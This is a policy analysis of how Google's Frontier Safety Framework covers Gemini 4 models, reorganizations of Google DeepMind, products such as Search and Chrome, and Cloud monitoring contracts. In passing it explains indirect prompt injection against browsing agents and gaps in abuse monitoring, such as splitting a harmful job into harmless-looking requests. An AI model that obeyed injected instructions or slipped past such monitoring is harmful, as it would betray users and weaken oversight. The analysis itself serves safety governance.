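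If Argon qualifies as a frontier model, it is hard to see why Hydrogen would not. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen, A Faster AI Model For Everyone* (2026) reported that, according to Google, Hydrogen narrowly beats Argon on the index. Google might still be tempted to treat Hydrogen differently, because it is cheaper than Carbon and Google positions it below both Carbon and Argon.

This matters because companies have used the "frontier" label to explain why they published less. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a technical safety report in 2025, it said the model was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune. Hydrogen also reaches far more people than the expensive models. Google gave free users of the Gemini app access to it and made it the default model for AI Mode in Search.

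Google's public descriptions don't make clear whether each release is a new model or a later version of Argon, and the rule applies differently in each case.

If Carbon came from its own training run, Google had to run a full test before giving it to cyber defenders in late October, unless it used the exception for trusted testers. Even with the exception, Google had to run the full test before the wider release. Hydrogen and Neon appear to have gone straight to a broad audience, so the exception would not have covered those launches.

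Even if Carbon shares Argon's training run, the case for a full retest is strong. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026), Google reported that Carbon produced secure code more than twice as often as Argon in internal tests. Carbon also scored 88.2 per cent on a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in real software, and Google calls it its strongest model for cybersecurity. These are material improvements in the ordinary sense of the word, in a domain where Google already could not rule out that Argon was approaching the CCL.

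Google could reply that its reasons for accepting the risk had not changed. Carbon uses the same layers of protection as Argon, and Google claims its safeguards block 99 per cent of offensive uses, according to Punto Informatico's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon disponibile per tutti*. If the safeguards were good enough for a model at the cyber CCL, they may be good enough for a stronger one.

That reply is weaker than it sounds because, even if a safeguard still misses only one attempt in a hundred, each miss becomes more dangerous as the model improves and gives the attacker more help. Before deciding that the same safeguards are adequate, Google should therefore measure how much more help Carbon can give. Public cyber benchmarks measure whether a model can find or exploit flaws, whereas the CCL concerns how much additional harm people could cause with the model's help.

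The same reasoning applies to Neon. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes "frontier-level capabilities" in a faster, cheaper model and says that Neon has protections comparable to Carbon's against cyber and biological misuse. It also says Neon refuses far fewer legitimate requests. Google would have to check that the looser filter did not let more harmful requests through as well. A capability test would not show this, so Google would need to test the safeguards too, both for Neon and for the less restricted cyber version that it planned to give trusted defenders.

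It is also unclear whether launching a new way to combine existing models requires a retest, because the trigger for a retest is a new version of a model. With Carbon's wider release, Google previewed Swarm, a feature that lets several agents work on different parts of a software project at once. Neon can direct a group of Hydrogen agents in a similar way. A group might manage a long cyber operation that none of its members could complete alone. Google's practice of testing models with extra software should catch some of this.

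The public record is incomplete on whether Google tested the three later models. A copy of the model-card index dated 23 November lists Argon but not Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon. Their absence does not establish that Google repeated the mistake it made with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The index doesn't support that conclusion. Its newest entry dates from 5 November, before the wider release of all three models, so it may have been out of date. Google's launch post for Neon refers readers to a Neon model card, which shows that a card could exist without appearing in the index. Playtech reported in late October that Google had not yet published full technical documentation for Carbon, but the model was then available only to selected defenders. Carbon and Hydrogen may also have cards that the index doesn't list, and even if they don't, that would not prove that Google had failed to test them.

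The margin between the alert thresholds and the CCLs has to be larger when Google releases a stronger model every couple of weeks. Google says it may test more often, or move the thresholds, if progress makes the margin too small. Argon was possibly already approaching two CCLs, so the safest course would have been to run the full test on each of the three later models, regardless of their training runs.

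## What did moving the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind change?

In October 2024 Google moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind, putting it under the same boss as the people who wrote the Framework. The move probably did not change whether Google had promised to apply the Framework to the app, because the promise applies to the model, and the app already ran on Gemini.

### What Google announced

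Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told employees about the move on 17 October. The app team, led by Sissie Hsiao, had been part of Knowledge and Information, the unit that runs Search. Pichai wrote in *The AI opportunity* (2024) that the team would join Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive. Hsiao would report to Hassabis, according to Mobile World Live's *Google moves Gemini AI team to DeepMind*.

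Pichai split up the rest of Hsiao's area. Google Assistant is the company's older voice assistant, and the teams working on it for devices and homes moved to Platforms and Devices. Prabhakar Raghavan left Knowledge and Information to become Google's chief technologist, and Nick Fox took over the unit, which kept Search, advertising, maps and shopping.

The stated benefits of the app team's move were that it would improve feedback loops, get new models into the app quickly, make post-training (the further training that follows a model's main training run) more efficient, and build on the app's momentum. Safety was not listed as a benefit. Pichai presented the changes as a way to "keep increasing the pace of progress".

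Pichai's memo to staff did not mention the Framework, which was already five months old, so it gives no support to the idea that Google moved the app to bring it under the Framework. The memo was short, though, and the omission does not mean that nobody at Google thought about safety.

Two of the stated benefits also affect safety. Google runs its lighter capability check after a round of post-training, so if the merged teams finish those rounds faster, the safety staff have more versions to check in the same time. But better feedback could help the safety staff, because the app team can see how people try to misuse Gemini.

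### The moves before it

Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, with its Google Brain team. Google kept responsible AI research in Google Research, under James Manyika, so for the next year the people building the most capable models and many of the people studying how to build them responsibly had different bosses.

In April 2024, Google moved all the teams that built AI models into Google DeepMind, along with the Responsible AI team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup* (2024). This time Pichai gave safety as a reason. Madhyamam Online's *Google to combine DeepMind and AI research teams, says CEO Sundar Pichai* quotes him as wanting Google to be the best at deploying "accurate, trustworthy, and transparent AI products". Google also centralized its trust and safety teams to standardize how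 they assess AI products.

The April reorganization probably mattered more to the Framework than the October one. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that it would establish "single access points" for product areas that wanted to build on the models. If Search and Gmail both get their models from Google DeepMind, the laboratory can test a model before either product releases it. The Framework appeared a month later, and this arrangement helps explain how one laboratory could write a policy for models that the whole company uses. The app team could get its models this way before it moved in October.

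### The moves after it

In 2025 Pichai appointed Koray Kavukcuoglu, then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, as Google's chief AI architect. Kavukcuoglu kept his DeepMind post and reported to Pichai in the new role. His task was to embed Gemini across Google's products, according to *Race to regain AI model supremacy*, a Reuters article in The Business Times.

Hassabis gave up daily management of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as a senior vice president. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, notes that Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai without the title of chief executive. The change was partly a formality, because Kavukcuoglu had already been overseeing model development for more than a year, according to five people who spoke to Reuters.

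In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis write that Kavukcuoglu's new job covers Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Google DeepMind therefore now manages two routes by which Gemini reaches the public, the consumer app and the tools for outside programmers.

### A shorter line of authority

After the Gemini app team moved into Google DeepMind in October 2024, Hassabis could settle disputes between that team and Google DeepMind's safety researchers himself. Before the move, he ran Google DeepMind, while Raghavan ran the organization that included the app team. If a safety researcher had wanted to delay a new feature in the app and the app team had refused, only Pichai could have settled the matter if Hassabis and Raghavan could not agree.

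For Google's other products, such a dispute would still go all the way up to Pichai.

| Product | Unit since October 2024 | Lowest manager above both the product and Google DeepMind's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google DeepMind | Head of Google DeepMind |
| Search | Knowledge and Information | Pichai |
| Gmail and Docs | Workspace | Pichai |
| Android, Chrome and home devices | Platforms and Devices | Pichai |
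| Gemini for Cloud customers | Google Cloud | Pichai |

Only the people running a product can apply safeguards such as identity checks and account closures. The head of Google DeepMind can therefore order both in the Gemini app, but he would need Fox's agreement to apply them in Search.

The move also gave Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council a clearer reason to review the app. The council evaluates the laboratory's "research, projects and collaborations" against Google's AI Principles, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page. An app built inside the laboratory fits that description more easily than one built in the Search unit. But the council applies the AI Principles rather than the Framework, so a council review would not by itself show that Google was following the Framework for the app.

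### Launch and safety under one head

A drawback of the move is that the same person is now responsible for both the app's growth and the safety work that might slow it down. The conflict existed before the move, since a laboratory that builds models always wants to release them, but the app added pressure to increase the number of users. In August 2026, Pichai cited the app's more than 950 million monthly users as one example of the company's momentum.

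Kavukcuoglu also took over when Google badly wanted to move faster. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its planned June launch. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged hundreds of employees at an April meeting to speed up, a person told Reuters. Google had also promised to spend up to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, which put pressure on Kavukcuoglu to deliver quickly, The Straits Times reported in *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*.

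How much this matters depends partly on who holds the job. A safeguard is weak if it works only under a manager who cares little for revenue. Some people who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google, though his allies inside the company rejected this. Senior leaders in Google Cloud welcomed his successor, Kavukcuoglu, and a source expected him to make Gemini more product-oriented, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*.

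Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum has to approve model releases. But a Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu has the final say on the laboratory's major decisions, and releasing a model near a CCL is surely one of them. Google has not said publicly whether he can overrule the forum.

Google's record since the move is mixed. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card five months after the app team arrived, so the shorter line of authority did not prevent that lapse. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. That release went better, because Google limited access despite strong commercial reasons to hurry. Kavukcuoglu argued for a gradual release, according to *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur. Google also said it would voluntarily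 give the American government early access and collect testers' comments before a wider launch.

Argon's restricted launch is decent evidence that one person can hold both jobs and still choose caution. But Google gave up fairly little by restricting it. The public waited only 13 days, and Anthropic had already restricted its own strongest model in a similar way. Pichai had also signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House the day before Google announced the restriction, so an unrestricted launch would have looked terrible. A harder test would be a delay of several months that let a rival get ahead.

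### The risk assessors who may have left

Both sides may no longer have the same boss. Darth Sahara (2026) reported on the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, that about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, were to leave Google DeepMind from September 2026. They would move to the Google unit that handles public policy and government relations.

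This claim calls for some caution because it rests on a brief secondhand report. It partly matches what two people told Reuters, which is that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced at a staff meeting on 6 August that several teams were moving from the laboratory into corporate Google. Those sources described the teams as non-technical, which is an odd description of people who assess nuclear and biological risks, unless they work mostly on policy. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the laboratory's structure.

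If the report is right, Google's October 2024 arrangement lasted less than two years for these staff. They would no longer work for the person responsible for the app's growth, which could make it easier for them to object to a launch. They would also be further from the engineers, which could make testing harder, because the Framework's tests need early access to unreleased models and people who know how to get the most out of them. A policy unit also has reasons to want good news, since part of its job is to reassure governments about Google.

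Anca Dragan, who helped introduce the Framework in 2024, co-wrote the October 2026 post on Argon's safety with Popa. This suggests some continuity in who speaks for Google on the subject, but it does not show where the risk assessors now work.

### Did the Framework's reach change?

The October 2024 move did not change the Framework's coverage if the Framework applies to models, because the Gemini app used a covered model both before and after. If the Framework instead applies to Google DeepMind, the organization that wrote it, the move brought one major product under it, while Search, Workspace, Android and Cloud remained outside.

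The evidence favors the first reading. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published five months before the move, already focused on models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published less than four months after the move, still begins with the severe risks of "foundation models", the large general models on which companies build their products. If Google had thought that the move brought the Gemini app under the policy for the first time, the second edition was the natural place to mention it.

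Google's February 2026 progress report supports the same conclusion, since it describes separate reviews for models and applications. By that description, new features in the Gemini app go through the application reviews, even though the app's team now works in the laboratory that approves the models.

The organizational reading also has strange results. For its first five months, a policy written mainly for Gemini would not have covered the Gemini app. And if coverage depended on which part of Google the Framework's staff worked in, moving the risk assessors to a policy unit could end the Framework's coverage of Gemini itself. Google is very unlikely to have intended its safety promises to change with each reorganization.

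In September, Google held Argon back from both Search and the Gemini app, even though Search had not moved into Google DeepMind. Both products received the model with the general release in October. This is some evidence that a single judgment about the model covered both products. It does not prove that the Framework was behind the decision, because Google might also have coordinated the launch for commercial reasons.

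The move did make it more likely that someone will carry out the promise, at least for the app. As chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu also has some influence over Search and Gmail, but Pichai created that post to get Gemini into more products, and Google has not said that it includes the power to keep Gemini out of a product.

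## Are the Gemini versions in Search, Workspace, Chrome and Android covered?

The Framework applies to any frontier Gemini model in these products, including versions that Google adapts for them. Gemini Nano, the small model that runs directly on Android phones, probably falls outside it. Checking a particular product against Google's published tests requires knowing which model the product runs. Google's model cards are useful for identifying the model in AI Mode, but they are incomplete for Workspace and of little help for AI Overviews or Chrome.

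### Where Google says it distributes each model

Recent Gemini model cards have a "Distribution" section, where Google lists the products and services that offer the model. The cards in the table below also give the model's results against the Framework or explain why Google relied on another model's results. Together, this information links a product to an assessed model, but it does not show that anyone tested the product itself.

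Of these products, AI Mode has the strongest link to the framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists AI Mode among the model's distribution channels and reports a full test in which the model reached no Critical Capability Level (CCL). Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first time Google had put its latest Gemini model into Search on launch day.

Since then, Google has released several versions of Flash, its faster and cheaper line. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) list AI Mode, but its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) does not.

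| Model | Date of card | AI Mode on the list? | Basis for the severe-risk findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Yes | Its own full test |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | Its own full test |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Yes | Results for 3.1 Pro, plus extra cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | No | Its own full test |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Yes | Results for 3.7 Flash |
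| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Yes | Its own full test |

None of the six lists includes Gmail, Docs, Meet, Chrome, Android or AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary search results). The list in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* doesn't include them either.

But a product can run a model without appearing on the list in its model card. According to the technology site tbreak, Google said at the launch of 3.8 Flash that the model was available in Gemini in Google Sheets, which is missing from the card. AI Overviews also runs on Gemini, according to Fortune. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists YouTube, so Google doesn't leave out its big consumer products as a rule. A product's absence from a list is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't use the model, though its presence is decent evidence that it does.

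The cards also don't show whether Search uses a customized version. Google lists AI Mode as a channel for 3.8 Flash itself and lists no separate Search model, but it could still have trained 3.8 Flash further for Search.

### When Google relies on another model's test

Google released two of the Flash models in AI Mode without fully testing either one. This seems reasonable for 3.8 Flash because it builds directly on 3.7 Flash, which Google had tested in full and released less than three weeks earlier. Google DeepMind found no meaningful new capabilities in the Framework's domains and concluded that 3.8 Flash was also unlikely to reach any CCL or TCL.

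The case of 3.5 Flash is more doubtful. Google DeepMind compared it with 3.1 Pro, then Google's most capable model, but 3.5 Flash builds on Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro builds on Gemini 3 Pro. Google describes 3.5 Flash as part of the "Gemini 3 series", but the Framework groups versions by training run. If the Flash and Pro lines came from separate foundational runs, 3.5 Flash was not a later version of 3.1 Pro, and a test of 3.1 Pro could not replace a full test of the Flash line.

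Google could answer that 3.5 Flash was not a frontier model, which would mean that even the lighter check was voluntary. That answer would fit poorly with Google's statement that the model "excels at agents and coding". It is also possible that the two lines share a training run, or that Google had already tested an earlier Flash model in full.

Google tested 3.1 Pro in February 2026, two months before it introduced the TCLs. In the May card for 3.5 Flash, Google cites version 3.1 of the Framework but reports only on the CCLs. AI Mode users therefore had a model with no published result for either TCL. Google may have checked the TCLs privately. By August, it was publishing TCL results for 3.7 Flash.

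The test of 3.7 Flash also shows why a cheaper model still needs attention. Some expert testers got accurate, usable information from it at every stage of both CBRN scenarios. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it towards some details. Six months earlier, in February, Google's best model, 3.1 Pro, had stayed below the same alert threshold.

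### How a product's version can differ from the assessed model

A product team can train a model further on its own kind of work. Google did something similar with Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model for reasoning about physical space that builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash and has its own model card (Google DeepMind, 2026). Under the Framework, a further-trained model counts as a version of the original, so the usual rule for retesting later versions applies.

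Specialization can greatly improve one of a model's abilities. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that the Cyber model produced 2.6 times more correct repairs to flaws in Chrome than the best commercial models, which were much larger. A Gemini version built for one product could likewise be unusually strong in a domain the Framework covers, even if it is ordinary in most other respects.

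In practice, Google accepts some difference between the version it tests and the version it releases. For Gemini 3 Pro, it ran its full CBRN tests on what it calls a "similar earlier version", then checked the final version for material changes and ran a few more tests as a precaution. This approach makes sense when the two versions are nearly identical, but less sense when Search has spent months training one of them on its own tasks.

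Google also wrote in its Gemini 3 Pro report that it would keep reassessing later versions until it retired the model or released a more capable one. Under that rule, once a more capable Gemini was out, a team could keep improving an older model in Gmail without anyone having to reassess it. The current Framework, version 3.1, has no such cutoff, so it is stricter on this point.

A team that wants a faster, cheaper model can distill a smaller one from a larger Gemini model. The Framework doesn't mention distillation, but the distilled model probably counts as a new model and needs a full test if it is at the frontier.

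**Tools and data.** A team can also connect the model to a search index, an inbox or a payment system without changing its weights. This doesn't create a new version in the ordinary sense, so it doesn't clearly trigger even the lighter check. Google accounts for tools when it first tests the model.

Google's testers measured the CBRN uplift from 3.7 Flash against what people could already find on the web. Access to an ordinary search index therefore gives an attacker little they don't already have. The danger comes from a model that can pick out the right pages, combine them and correct the attacker's mistakes.

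### Agents in Chrome and Workspace

Chrome's browsing agent can open pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. With this access, a model can submit a booking form, whereas in a chat window the same model could only explain how to complete it. Google DeepMind has published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which is designed for this kind of work, but that does not establish which model Chrome uses.

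Google's testers try to give a model extra software, known as scaffolding, to capture abilities that come from tools. Google's stated aim in version 3.1 of the Framework is to assess the "systems that will likely be produced with the model". If a model can do little damage even with good tools, putting it in a browser shouldn't make it dangerous.

Google based its cyber tests on a study of more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms. It split each attack into seven stages, from scouting the target to the attacker's final actions. Specialists then estimated what each stage cost and how much of it AI could automate. This analysis helped Google interpret Gemini 3 Pro's results on difficult hacking challenges. The model solved 11 of the 12 challenges in an older set, but did not complete any of the 13 in a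 newer set from start to finish.

A browsing agent would be most useful in stages that involve ordinary websites, such as collecting information about a company's staff. Scaffolding can reproduce most of that, but it is harder to reproduce the access Chrome has in real use to the accounts a particular person is logged in to. Google also says only that it "seeks" to add appropriate scaffolding, which doesn't guarantee that the test setup will be as capable as the eventual product.

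An agent can also improve while its tools stay the same, because how well it uses them depends partly on the model's weights. On OSWorld-2.0, a benchmark for operating a computer, 3.6 Flash scored 33.8 per cent and 3.7 Flash scored 47.9 per cent. The lighter check should catch a jump like this, since Google looks at general benchmarks.

The Framework's misuse tests mostly concern a user who wants to do harm, but with a browsing agent, the attacker may be someone other than the user. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) gives the example of an agent that summarizes a person's latest emails. The user's request is harmless, but one of the emails may contain a hidden instruction to do something else.

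None of the five CCLs measures resistance to prompt injection. This omission is usually right, because an agent that sends one person's files to a thief causes serious harm, but not on the scale the Framework addresses. An attack that worked in millions of browsers on the same day might reach that scale, though, and a test of how much the model helps a hacker would not reveal the weakness.

Google tests for prompt injection separately from the CCLs. On thezvi, Mowshowitz calls Argon's resistance world class and reports Google's finding that it withstood attacks "in most test scenarios". Since some attacks got through, the browser needs its own protections, such as asking the user to confirm a payment. The Framework counts these protections when assessing the remaining risk only if the model has reached a CCL or TCL. Below those levels, it leaves them to Google's other policies.

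Workspace has a clearer example in Spark, an agent in the Gemini app that runs around the clock for paying subscribers. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* says that Spark uses Workspace apps as tools and can draft emails, consolidate files and update documents. Google moved Spark to 3.7 Flash on launch day and named it on the model's distribution list. Spark therefore works inside people's email and files using a model with a full published assessment, even though Gmail and Docs are not on the list.

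### Gemini Nano and the models that phones call

Gemini Nano has to run within a phone's memory and battery limits, so it is much smaller than the models in Google's data centers. It is almost certainly much less capable than Argon, so it probably doesn't meet the Framework's definition of a frontier model. That definition compares a model with Google's other models but doesn't specify which ones. Nano may well match some of the small ones, but if that were enough, nearly every model would qualify as frontier.

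If Gemini Nano is not a frontier model, the framework doesn't require Google to test it fully, make a safety case for it or decide whether its remaining risk is acceptable, and even the lighter check is optional.

Google explained in the 3.1 Pro model card why it concentrates on its strongest models. If a frontier model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the CCL. A small model would be even less likely to reach it. But this reasoning fails once the frontier model has crossed the alert threshold. Google's leading models have been past the cyber alert threshold since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is why Google ran extra cyber tests on 3.5 Flash. 3.7 Flash has since reached the CBRN alert threshold too. In those two domains, the only remaining reason to leave Nano untested is its small size.

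That is probably enough for now, but "frontier" is a relative standard, while a CCL is roughly fixed. As phone models improve, one of them could become as capable as today's Flash models and still be far behind Google's best. It could then approach a CCL without becoming a frontier model, and Google would not have promised to test it. Google also can't monitor a conversation that never leaves the phone, so it would rely more heavily on whatever refusals it had trained into the model.

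Google DeepMind's model-card index has no entry named Gemini Nano in the copy dated 23 November 2026. (Nano Banana 2.1, which is listed, is an image model.) Google has published cards for a robotics model that runs on the device itself and for a very cheap model aimed at jobs such as translation (*Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card*, 2026), so small size doesn't explain Nano's absence. Google may have documented Nano elsewhere, so the missing entry is not evidence that Nano went untested.

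Android phones also send harder requests to larger models in Google's data centers, often through the Gemini app. Google lists the app for every model in the table, but for 3.7 Flash it lists the app only for Spark. The Framework covers those larger models if they are at the frontier, so it can apply to one answer on a phone and not to the next, and the user may not notice.

### A Gemini 4 model on its way to AI Mode

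Suppose Google trains a new Gemini 4 model and Search adapts it for AI Mode. In its first full test, the model falls just below the CBRN CCL. The table shows what happens to the model up to and after launch.

| Step | What the Framework requires |
|---|---|
| Google gives the model to engineers in Search | No full test yet, because they are Google employees |
| Google releases the model to developers | Full test required |
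| Search trains it further on long research tasks | Lighter check required, small-scale danger tests optional |
| The lighter check finds a material improvement | Full retest required if the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk |
| Search distills a faster model for simple questions | Distillation unmentioned; full test required if the new model is at the frontier, lighter check optional if it isn't |
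| Search replaces the general safety filter with its own | Retest unmentioned; approval of the remaining risk required if the model is at a misuse CCL or TCL |
| Google launches the adapted model in AI Mode | Same approval required at a misuse CCL or TCL |
| Search later lets the model order goods from suppliers | Retest unmentioned |

The further training is the most likely reason for a retest. Suppose it makes the model much better at reading a hundred scientific papers and working out which method is most likely to succeed. The Search team wanted that ability, but it would also help someone planning a biological attack. The original model was just below the CCL, so even a moderate gain could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. Google should then run a new full test before releasing the adapted model in AI Mode, even if developers have been using the original for weeks.

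Replacing the filter requires a different kind of check. Google includes product-level filtering among the safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro, so using the same weights in another product does not carry over all of the protection. Closing accounts is also less useful in Search, because people can search without signing in. If the adapted model reached the critical capability level (CCL), evidence that the safeguards work in the Gemini app would not be enough to approve it for AI Mode.

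The ability to order goods is the hardest step to classify. The weights haven't changed, so there is no new version to compare with the old one. But a model that can order goods could obtain materials for a biological attack, which it can't do by giving advice. Google might have allowed for this in the first test if its testers foresaw that the model would place orders. If they didn't, the Framework relies on monitoring after launch, when people already have the feature. Google could close this gap by running the lighter check whenever a product gives a model a powerful new tool.

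## What applies to companies that use Gemini through Google Cloud?

The Framework places no duties on Google's customers. A bank that builds a chatbot on Gemini does not sign the Framework, and does not have to test the model or report misuse under it. Google instead trains Gemini to refuse certain requests, and its Cloud contracts include further safeguards that let it monitor use and cut off access. In the second half of 2026, Google tightened those contracts for some of its strongest models, but by default its staff still may not read the logs of customers on a master agreement.

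### What the contract adds

Refusal training comes with the model, but Google needs a customer's agreement for monitoring, account closures and identity checks, because these involve looking at the customer's data or denying it a service it pays for. Google gets this agreement through the Google Cloud Platform Terms of Service, its standard online contract, and two policies on acceptable and prohibited uses. According to Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring page, employees may contact a customer about suspicious prompts. A customer that fails to deal with the problem, or whose abuse is severe or repeated, may lose access to the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform or to all of Google Cloud, including any website and databases it keeps there.

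Most of the duties fall on the customer. Google can suspend a start-up for misusing Gemini, but under the monitoring rules the start-up has no way to check that Google tested Gemini first.

The July 2026 edition of Google Cloud's Service Specific Terms, which add rules for individual products, also makes the customer "solely responsible" for what an AI agent does and for deciding which systems it may use. If a retailer's Gemini agent damaged a supplier's database, Google could cite this clause in a dispute with the retailer. Google would still have to do whatever testing it had promised for the model, because the Framework doesn't make testing depend on who pays for the damage.

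### How Google monitors most Gemini models

For most Gemini models, automated classifiers look for signs of abuse. If they find something that needs investigation, Google may log the customer's prompts, keep them for up to 90 days and let authorized employees read them. Google doesn't mention logging Gemini's responses, so an employee might see what someone asked for without seeing whether Gemini provided it.

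Customers on a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract typical of larger companies, are exempt from this logging by default, so an investigator has little to examine afterwards. Google doesn't state that it turns the classifiers off for these customers, and the model still refuses whatever Google trained it to refuse.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A bank can't easily let a supplier's staff read prompts full of account details, and a bank is unlikely to be planning a biological attack. But if the bank puts a Gemini assistant in its app, the exemption also covers prompts from every member of the public who uses it.

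In the August 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, customers on standard terms could also use a form to request an exception. If Google approved the request, it stored none of their prompts. The form no longer appears in the 23 November version.

Some customers want Google to keep none of their data, an arrangement called zero data retention. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, avoiding the abuse logs is not enough to achieve this. Gemini caches inputs and outputs for up to 24 hours by default to speed up its answers. The Interactions API, which developers use for longer conversations and background tasks, also stores them unless the customer turns storage off. If the customer connects Gemini to Google Search, Google keeps the queries for up to three days, and the customer cannot disable this. Google keeps all this data for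 speed, convenience or debugging, so preventing its storage removes little that Google would use to catch misuse.

Google also promises not to train any AI model on the abuse logs. Read literally, that includes the classifiers that detect abuse, so if a customer's log reveals a new way of tricking Gemini, Google can't train them on that example to catch the next attempt. Its engineers could presumably still write a new rule by hand.

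### The stricter terms for "Google Frontier Models"

Google has separate rules for "Google Frontier Models" in Section 34 of the Service Specific Terms. Google says on its monitoring page that it may log prompts and responses for these models, and it does not mention requiring a classifier to flag something first. It stores the logs in the customer's own cloud environment for up to 30 days. Software can analyze patterns of use and break the text into anonymized "shingles", short overlapping pieces that make similar passages easy to find.

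This should help catch a careful attacker who splits a job into twenty requests that each look harmless. Software with a month of logs has a better chance of connecting those requests than software that checks one prompt at a time.

For customers on a master agreement, though, only software may review the logs. Google states that Section 34 gives it no right to human review, and that the logs therefore meet its zero-data-retention standard for these customers. "Zero" is a loose description, since the logs can last 30 days. For customers on the standard terms, employees may still read flagged prompts. Google describes no way for either group to opt out of the logging itself.

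So Google now has a log of what a large customer does with these models, while by default it has none for other Gemini models. Someone still has to decide what to do when the software finds a suspicious pattern. Unless the customer agrees to let Google read the evidence, Google may have to raise the matter without any employee having seen it.

It is hard to tell which models these rules cover. The table combines the monitoring page with the entries in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

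| Model | General release on the platform | Contract label |
|---|---|---|
| Argon | 13 October | None given |
| Argon Cyber Permissive | 13 October, approved customers only | Google Frontier Model, on the monitoring page |
| Carbon | 10 November | None given |
| Carbon for cyber | 10 November, approved customers only | None given |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | None given |
| Neon | 18 November | Google Frontier Model under Section 34, in the release notes |
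| Neon for cyber | 23 November, approved customers only | Google Frontier Cyber Model under Section 31, in the release notes |

The two sources conflict over Neon. The monitoring page lists only Argon Cyber Permissive, even in the version dated five days after Google called Neon a Frontier Model. The most likely explanation is that Google hadn't updated the list. A bank that uses Neon should assume that Google may log its conversations.

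The meaning of the "Google Frontier Cyber Model" label is even less clear. In the Neon entry, Google refers readers to the monitoring page for details, but that page mentions neither the label nor Section 31. The label could carry its own rules, or it could be a new name and section number for the existing ones. Google does renumber these terms; in the July edition, Section 31 covered Gemini Enterprise and Gemini for Government, and Section 34 covered Apigee, a tool for managing programming interfaces.

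In that edition, from 28 July, the frontier rules did not yet have either number. On 25 August, the monitoring page still did not include them between the rules for Google's ordinary models and those for other companies' models, where they now appear. Google's guide to zero data retention did not mention them on 30 October, and the release notes cited Section 34 on 18 November. Google therefore probably added the frontier rules between late August and mid-November. October is a fair guess, because the only model on the monitoring page's list came out that month.

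Google probably added these measures partly because of the Framework, but this is an inference. On the monitoring page, Google says their purpose is safe use of the models and compliance with the customer's agreement, and doesn't mention the Framework. The best evidence for a link is in the Argon safety report, where Google lists monitoring after launch and account enforcement among its safety mitigations, just before the Framework assessment.

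"Frontier" also has a different meaning in the contract. Argon is a frontier model under the Framework, but its ordinary version has no contract label. So a customer can't tell from the label whether the Framework covers a model.

### The Fairwind Program

Google relies most on the contract when it removes some of the model's refusals. It does this for security specialists through the Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced on 2 September as limited access for governments and trusted partners.

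Google gave priority to government agencies, national cyber authorities, critical infrastructure operators and core technology platforms, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Fairwind Programme With Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*. The infrastructure operators include hospitals, telephone companies, energy suppliers and financial networks. Some partners may not get the special cyber models, which Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes as exclusive to "a set of" partners.

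The models are versions of Gemini for defensive security work. Google began with 3.8 Flash Cyber, which it trained further for this work, and now offers "cyber-permissive" versions of Argon, Carbon and Neon. Partners may use them for authorized attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis. These tasks are dual-use, meaning that criminals would want the same help. An ordinary version of Gemini has to handle such requests cautiously because it can't identify the user.

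The term "guardrail-free" in the headline *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) is stronger than the program's rules support. Google has moved many of the guardrails from the model to the people around it. The name "cyber-permissive" suggests that Google loosened only the cyber refusals, in which case the model should still refuse to help with a biological weapon.

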